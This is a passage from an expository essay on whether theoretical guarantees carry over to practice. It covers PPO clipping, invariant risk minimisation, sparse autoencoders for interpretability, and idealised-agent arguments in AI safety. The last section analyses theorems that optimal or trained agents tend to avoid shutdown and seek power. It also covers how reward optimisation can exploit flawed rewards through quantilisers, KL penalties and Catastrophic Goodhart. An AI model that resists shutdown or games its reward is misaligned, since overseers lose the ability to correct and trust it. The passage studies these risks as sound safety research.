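where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearer end of it. Suppose a good action has a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. For a bad action, there is no reward for going below 8%. If r has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake.

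The clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, but the unclipped one can be higher than the true reward. As *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, the usual form of PPO therefore loses the guarantee of improvement. PPO's designers did have experimental support for clipping. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 over seven simulated robotics tasks. A version with an adjustable divergence penalty averaged 0.74. A version with neither averaged −0.39, because the agent did extremely badly on one task.

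### What keeps PPO stable

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether clipping keeps the policy within its limits. On the humanoid task, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, so it can push a ratio past the limit. Once that happens, the ratio's gradient is zero, so clipping does not bring it back.

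The average divergence stayed small, much as in TRPO, but it depended on details that the theory does not cover. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that the 2017 paper leaves out or barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. With these additions, the divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell, whereas without them it kept rising, even though the clipping was the same.

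Engstrom and colleagues then removed the additions from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO. These are the average rewards on three simulated robots:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

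Without the additions, PPO and TRPO were within 100 points of each other on every robot. The additions raised PPO's reward by 132 to 557 points and TRPO's by 259 to 444. Most of PPO's lead over TRPO therefore came from code unrelated to trust regions, and TRPO with the additions beat PPO on the humanoid.

Removing the clipping made no clear difference on the humanoid, but it reduced the reward by 6% on Hopper and 13% on Walker2d. Learning rates help explain why these losses are so much smaller than the score of −0.39 in the 2017 paper would suggest. The 2017 comparison kept the other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues retuned them and found that the best learning rates without clipping were about five to eight times lower. Most likely, policy gradient methods need small steps, as the theory implies, and clipping is one of several ways to keep the steps small.

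The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its advantages exactly. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how inaccurate agents' estimates are in practice. PPO and TRPO typically estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. On the humanoid task, these estimates correlated poorly with one based on ten million pairs, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The value networks that agents use to calculate advantages were wrong by about 50%. Even so, agents without these networks earned almost ten times less reward.

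Ilyas and colleagues also compared the objective that the algorithms maximise with the true reward. The two agreed early in training. Later, steps that raised the objective often lowered the reward, and for PPO this happened even when they used far more data than usual. The agents still improved, and the paper does not explain how.

### Trust regions in language models

PPO became the standard optimiser for training language models from human feedback, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In this setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model, separate from PPO's clipping between one update and the next.

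GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, has no value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains. This calculation does not discount later rewards, which means that γ = 1. The constant C then involves a division by zero, so the 2015 theorem can't apply in its original form.

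PPO's limit on the ratio r has another weakness when the vocabulary is large. The share of probability that moves between tokens is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token it sampled, which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a noisy estimate from a single sample. If a rare token rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, its ratio is 10, far outside the limit, even though less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. When a common token falls from 90% to 75%, 15% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.83, within the limit.

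Several recent methods return to the theory. *BandPO* (2026) uses a limit on the divergence to derive a clipping range for each token that depends on the token's probability. *TROLL* (2025), which calls clipping "purely heuristic", replaces it with a projection that enforces an explicit trust region. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts again from the 2015 bound. Researchers are still using the bound to design new methods after eleven years, although it has never guaranteed that PPO improves a policy.

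### Learning what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) addresses a harder problem, because it is meant for situations the designer has not seen. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that learns to recognise cows by their green surroundings and then fails on a cow on a beach. The paper proposes collecting data from several *environments*, such as different countries. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the learner can detect that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and it should ignore that link.

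Their numerical example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the environment where σ² is 10 and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the one where it is 20. Ordinary training on the combined data gives weights in between, so it relies almost entirely on X₂, which is nearly a copy of Y. If a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, the prediction will be wrong by more than 900,000. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments, and it remains so whatever happens to X₂.

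IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w that uses it. It minimises the total loss over the training environments on the condition that the same w is the best possible predictor from Φ in each of them. In the example, this forces Φ to discard X₂. Checking the condition requires a separate optimisation for every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a relaxed version, IRMv1, in which Φ makes the predictions itself. It minimises the sum over environments of

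Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(wΦ) at w = 1)²

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e. The slope is zero if multiplying every prediction by some constant w would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, a representation meets the original condition in all environments if it does so in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments. They tried and failed to extend the theorem to nonlinear models, and said so. They hoped that far fewer environments would often be enough, since two were enough in their experiments.

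One of those experiments used a neural network and coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% of a network given the test images in grey. The property appeared to carry over from linear models to a neural network.

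### Unstable features that pass the test

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of classification in which only some features have a stable relationship with the label. In the linear case, they proved that IRM's best solution is correct only if there are more training environments than unstable features.

For example, suppose two unstable features have the same spread in every environment. For objects with a positive label, their averages are 1 and 3 in one training environment and 3 and 1 in the other, and for negative labels the signs are reversed. Each feature's relationship with the label changes, but the sum of the two averages 4 for positive labels and −4 for negative labels in both environments. The best predictor based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM accepts it and prefers it to ignoring the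 features, since it lowers the loss. If the averages for positive labels in a new environment are −2 and −2, the sum will point to the wrong label. A third training environment would usually have revealed the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than anyone has environments.

In the nonlinear case, they constructed a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can have a tiny IRM penalty and match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and if the unstable relationships reverse, it is wrong nearly all the time. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective.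 Gradient descent might never find it, but nothing in the objective would prevent it from doing so.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem in the relaxation. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

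Labels are +1 or −1. Let a be the prediction when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b the prediction when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. In the opposite cases the predictions are −a and −b. Full IRM gives a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. But a = 0.96 with b = 0.29 also passes IRMv1's test, because no rescaling would improve it in any of these environments. This solution has a lower training loss than full IRM's, so IRMv1 with a large λ selects it. Ordinary training gives 0.94 and 0.45, which depends less on colour than the IRMv1 solution does. In the test environment the losses are 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1.

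More training environments do not help if colour is a good guide in all of them. The requirement changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so a predictor that meets it in two environments meets it in every one. IRMv1 found the right answer in the original experiment because the probabilities happened to suit it. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the new probabilities, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, though no worse. They also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling error. Changing the probabilities by half a percentage point or less can make a predictor that always answers zero the only strictly invariant one.

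### Benchmarks, replies and repairs

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four designers, compared nine methods on seven datasets for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, handled new environments as well as the best methods.

They also argued that such a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1's settings in the 2019 experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody has in real use. With randomly chosen settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training on the original coloured digits. But choosing the settings using only the training environments would have produced a predictor worse than one that always answers zero.

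IRM's defenders can reply that the method was never supposed to win everywhere. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found no clear winner when only the mix of inputs changes between environments. They also found that when there are hidden common causes, or some inputs are effects of the outcome, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has, while IRM gets close to the right solution with a finite amount. Their proof covers polynomial models as well as linear ones. The 2019 paper had suggested that ordinary training should do well on images that people label by looking at them, because the relationship between picture and label is then much the same everywhere. This may explain part of the benchmark result, since the benchmark consists of image classification. But this defence narrows the claim for IRM considerably, because a user would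 have to know which kind of shift to expect.

Researchers have tried to repair different parts of IRM. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, argue that penalties like IRM's tend to be either too strong to optimise reliably or too weak to work, so they start training from a network that already contains many different useful features. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tries to extend the approach beyond the linear models of the original theorem. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns to divide the data into environments when they are unlabelled. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 still does not reliably achieve invariance, and proposes extending its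 penalty to simulated environments.

### Losing an explanation and losing a property

PPO, like Adam and AlphaGo Zero, could succeed without its theorem because its developers could measure what they wanted and keep whatever raised the reward, including additions that no theory suggested. PPO had already proved useful by the time Engstrom and colleagues showed that the theoretical explanation of its success was largely wrong.

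IRM's designers wanted good performance in environments they had no data from, so they could not measure that performance and use it to correct their mistakes. A user could train a predictor with IRM on two environments, see a low loss and a small penalty, and have no sign that the predictor still depends on colour. The theorem was the main reason to trust IRM for this purpose, but it covered only linear models with many environments.

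The proofs would also have been a better guide to IRM's results than to PPO's. Bartha's method, which checks what a proof uses against what the target has, would have worked well for IRM, because the proof uses linearity and a large number of environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found failures when either is missing. Arjovsky and colleagues had also asked whether some predictors that are not invariant might pass both the loss and the penalty, and Kamath and colleagues found that some do. For PPO, the same check shows that TRPO lost the guarantee of improvement when it replaced the penalty, but nobody could have used the check to predict that PPO would be used to train language models.

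Checking a proof in this way therefore seems a better guide to whether a guarantee carries over than to whether an algorithm will be useful. This makes it more suitable for safety arguments, which depend on the guarantee. But in both of these cases the check would have shown that the guarantee did not carry over, and a developer with a useful algorithm but no guarantee would still have needed another reason to trust it.

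## From a toy model of superposition to sparse autoencoders

A developer with no guarantee might still trust a network after looking inside it. One of the main tools for doing so, the sparse autoencoder, was inspired partly by a toy model small enough to solve by hand. Researchers transferred the toy model's assumptions about how networks represent information, but had no theorem to transfer.

### More features than dimensions

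A layer with m neurons turns each input into m numbers, its *activations*, which form a vector in m-dimensional space. Many neurons respond to several unrelated *features*, which are recognisable properties of the input such as French text or a dog's ear. This makes them harder to interpret than neurons that respond to only one feature.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation called the *superposition hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons. Because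 the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present also looks like faint traces of others. This *interference* matters little if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely present.

In the toy model, each of n features has a strength xᵢ, which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n strengths into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

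x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a list of adjustable constants (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing the m most important features and ignoring the rest, because storing any extra feature would increase the loss through interference by more than it would reduce it. The ReLU changes this because it removes all negative interference when only one feature is present, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

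### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features with m = 2. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With S at 80%, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. With S at 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon is easy to check by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447, and only feature 1 is present, at full strength:

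| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | After adding the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The recovery is perfect. But at half strength, feature 1 gives an output of only 0.28, because the bias that removes interference also shrinks weak features. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets a false output of 0.447.

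Sparsity determines how often this can happen. If each feature is present half the time, 81% of inputs contain at least two features, compared with about 2% if each is present 5% of the time.

The network switches between arrangements abruptly as sparsity changes. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved upper and lower bounds on the loss of such models, and these bounds are tight when features are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

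### From the toy model to a method

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a network. They could then argue, for example, that a model has no machinery for deliberate deception. One route they suggested was *sparse coding*, a technique from the 1990s that represents each data point as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sparse coding normally has to search for the best combination for each data point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single trained layer:

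z = ReLU(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is a real network's activation vector. The list z has many more entries than h, called *latents*, and the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations, and the second penalises active latents, so most of them stay at zero.

The formula for z has the same form as the toy model's output, but the toy network was trained to recover features that its designers had generated. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so an SAE can only be trained to reconstruct h. It will find the features only if sparsity is enough to determine them.

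SAEs take three assumptions from the toy model: each feature is a single direction, only a few features are present at once, and the same directions can be reused for every input. These assumptions are true by construction in the toy model but are hypotheses when applied to a language model.

Even if all three are true, the dictionary with the lowest loss may be wrong. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when the word is "short". The correct dictionary needs two latents with a total strength of 2. If we replace the second direction with one halfway between the two, a single latent of strength 1.41 reconstructs the vector just as well, so the loss is lower. The latent for S then does not activate on "short", even though the word begins with S. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that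 Chanin and colleagues found this error in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. It also describes data with exactly two true features for which a random dictionary of 1,000 directions has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

### Early dictionaries

The first results were encouraging. In 2023 two groups trained SAEs on small language models and found latents for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents that seemed to respond to deception, power-seeking and vulnerable code, and setting some of these latents to chosen values changed the model's output as expected. But these were selected successes, and the researchers expected a full list of features to be orders of magnitude longer than theirs.

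Board games allowed a stricter test, because the true state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained on records of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well individual latents identified properties of the board. Dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.11, so the SAEs had captured some of what the network had learned. But *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, scored 0.98.

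### Comparisons with simple baselines

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier based on a few latents should ignore superficial patterns and perform better under this distribution shift than a probe that uses every activation.

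The opposite happened. Linear probes scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set. Classifiers with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the new prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

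Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. Looking at the latents had revealed that only the harmless prompts in the training data included questions, so a classifier could have learned to look for question marks. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should do best in this comparison, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the usefulness of SAEs than about the superposition hypothesis.

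Other comparisons gave similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift. SAEs did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in all four settings. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that they repeatedly saw promising gains at first, which disappeared once they found a strong baseline. *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model towards it. Prompting was best for steering, simple statistics of the activations were best for detection, and SAEs lagged on both tasks. Shi and colleagues note that steering results depend on how researchers select the latents, so a better selection method might narrow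 the gap in steering.

### Known features and random directions

These contests can't show why SAEs fall short. The features might not be sparse directions, or the SAEs might fail to find them. To separate these explanations, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity.

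When all features were equally common, one popular design explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The data satisfied the toy model's assumptions by construction, so the SAEs themselves caused these failures.

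Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping parts of them random. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on common tests:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents match descriptions in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One latent detects a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
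| Editing a latent changes one fact and spares others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. But the result means that a convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding direction.

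Learned directions do matter on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages. With rare latents weighted more heavily, SAEs beat every baseline at every layer and dictionary size in the main tests on Gemma-2-9B. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the raw activations on every task. But without the weighting, the learned latents also did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

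### Productive, but is it true?

In a reply to a comment on *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC justified ranking the superposition models above all of deep learning theory by pointing out that at least one leading AI company uses variants of SAEs in production, although the mathematics behind them is far simpler. Production use is a fair measure of influence, but sparse coding is decades older than the toy model, which mainly gave people a reason to apply the technique to language models. In the terms used for belief propagation, the link between the toy model and SAEs is mostly a shared motivation.

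Critics can also point out that the tool could be useful even if the assumptions were false. The latent that exposed the question marks had to respond to them, but it did not have to be one of the model's basic units. Smith and colleagues doubt that such "true concepts" exist.

The direct evidence on the assumptions is mixed. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, which no single direction can capture, though Shi and colleagues note that compressing several related one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accepts that some features have a more complicated geometry than single directions, but says sparse coding can still find local structure in them. Some of what SAEs fail to reconstruct may come from dense activity, which would violate the sparsity assumption. It is also unclear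 whether a dictionary's directions are basic units. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, combinations of about four smaller parts explained 55% of the directions' variance.

Neurons that respond to several features inspired the superposition hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes one, in which chance aligns several features with the same neuron early in training and further training reinforces the overlap. But the failures of SAEs do not refute superposition. The error with "short" can occur with two perpendicular features and no superposition, and Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs failed on data known to contain superposition.

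In *Position*, a 2026 paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the successes and failures by arguing that SAEs are weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind team's experience, though Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in datasets without using SAEs. Errors also matter less in discovery, because a person can check each suggestion and discard the bad ones. They matter much more for the safety argument that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. To show that a model has no feature for deception, researchers would need a complete list of its features, and SAEs are worst at finding features that are rarely active.

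## Idealised agents in arguments about AI safety

Elhage and colleagues hoped to examine a model's features to find out whether it can deceive people. Other researchers reason about how an AI system would behave by studying agents simple enough to prove theorems about. They have argued that advanced AI would be dangerous, based on how an agent that pursues its goal perfectly would behave. They have also proposed two designs meant to be safe: quantilisers, which limit how hard an agent optimises, and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

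### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches its off-switch and stays off forever. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor and can then settle permanently in either a workshop or a garden. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only its final location matters. Let the rewards for the three outcomes be 5, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six ways to assign them, and being off gets the 5 in only two. In the other four, the best policy is to go right. If the corridor led to 99 places instead of two, going right would be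 best for 99% of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 in the corridor, where it can choose the better of two outcomes. Going right therefore gives the robot more power, and is also optimal for most assignments of rewards.

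The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. Roughly, if one set contains a copy of the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other outcome, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those very different from the game's usual score.

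The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with three possible outcomes and another leads more directly to two of those outcomes. The first state has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the outcome that only this state offers is the best.

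### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking one at random. If the robot's designer assigns the reward of 5 to being off, an optimal robot will go left, even though most rearrangements of the rewards would send it right.

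Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post presenting the results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the kind of environment the theorem covers.) He objected mainly that the post gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. During training, reward makes some behaviour more likely by changing the network's parameters. The trained agent need not represent reward or try to get more of it.

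The off-switch experiment by Leike and colleagues supports this objection. An optimal agent would have pressed the button, as A2C did, but Rainbow did not.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later showed, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, that agents tend to seek power if their decisions are *retargetable*, even if the agents are not optimal. An agent's decisions are retargetable if changing its reward function, or some similar parameter, can redirect it towards other outcomes.

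In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) applied this idea to agents that learn a goal during training. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

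Now suppose the agent has to choose whether to shut down in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards there, so a goal that fits the data still fits after we rearrange those rewards. If shutting down is best for one such goal, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting, and get another goal that fits but for which shutting down is not best. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

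This result is partly due to how the model scores shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, so the agent would choose shutdown over that state only if the shutdown reward were more than 100. If every available state had a negative reward instead, the agent would choose shutdown.

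The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Training on real data clearly favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, which is why networks generalise at all. Nobody knows whether the goals it favours are more or less likely than average to involve avoiding shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that theorems with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for most goals. It adds that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

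The argument for danger therefore depends mostly on premise 2, that trained agents resemble the idealised ones. However, a warning that an agent may be dangerous needs less support than a reassurance that it is safe. The theorems make it plausible, in Bartha's sense, that a trained agent would avoid shutdown, which is enough reason to test whether it does, whereas an equally plausible argument for safety would not be enough reason to skip the test.

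### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

An agent that maximises an objective can do great harm if the objective leaves something out. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* as a safer alternative. MIRI's post *New paper* (2015) summarises this work.

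A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, whatever the harm consists of.

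Suppose the trusted distribution causes an expected harm of 0.0001, because one action in 10,000 is a catastrophe with a harm of 1. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. It reaches this limit only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. If the catastrophic actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the expected harm stays at 0.0001. A maximiser always takes the top-ranked action, even if that action is catastrophic. Reducing q to 0.0001 raises the limit to 1, which guarantees nothing. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

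People could build something very close to this ideal by sampling 10,000 actions from a model of human behaviour and picking one of the best 100 at random. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore easier to satisfy than usual. The main difficulty is premise 4, because the theorem limits harm relative to the trusted distribution, while safety requires harm to be low in absolute terms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantiliser to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Even checking one is laborious, since we would need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it causes a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 actions.

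The limit also weakens as the agent makes more decisions. A 1% chance of catastrophe per decision becomes 63% over 100 independent decisions, compared with about 1% for the trusted distribution. If two actions are harmful only together, quantilising each decision separately can make the pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but then the agent optimises each decision much less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming the costs of different steps are independent.

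Another limitation, which Ryan Carey points out in *when to use quantilization* (2019), is that the guarantee works best if the effects missing from the utility function can only be bad. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The trusted distribution does no harm on average, but the top 1% might consist entirely of harmful actions, in which case the quantiliser would do 1,000 of harm every time. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee. Carey thinks it is still unclear whether any important real tasks suit a quantiliser.

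The trusted distribution also determines whether a quantiliser seeks power. Turner's later theorems apply to quantilisers that treat all plans as equally trustworthy, so choosing at random from the top fraction of plans does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power.

Developers may not accept the loss in performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers this kind of limited optimisation and does not expect its safety benefits to justify that loss, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It gives more encouraging evidence for limiting how far ahead an agent optimises. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents using only short-term outcomes and an overseer's approval. This prevented the agents from learning multi-step plans to exploit their reward, including in a programming task.

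### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers who train language models from human feedback already use a heuristic relative of the quantiliser. They start from a reference model and maximise

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Like a trusted distribution, the reference model is supposed to keep the trained model close to behaviour for which the reward is reliable.

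A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can't make any action more than 100 times as likely, but the divergence penalty sets no such limit. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so it can stay small while a rare action becomes far more common. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and training raises it to 1% while reducing the probability of every other response by the same proportion. The response is now 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 4.6 for the quantiliser. If that response is harmful, the trained policy is more dangerous than the quantiliser despite its much smaller divergence.

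Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely. They write the reward as the true usefulness of a response plus an error, and consider how often the error is very large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

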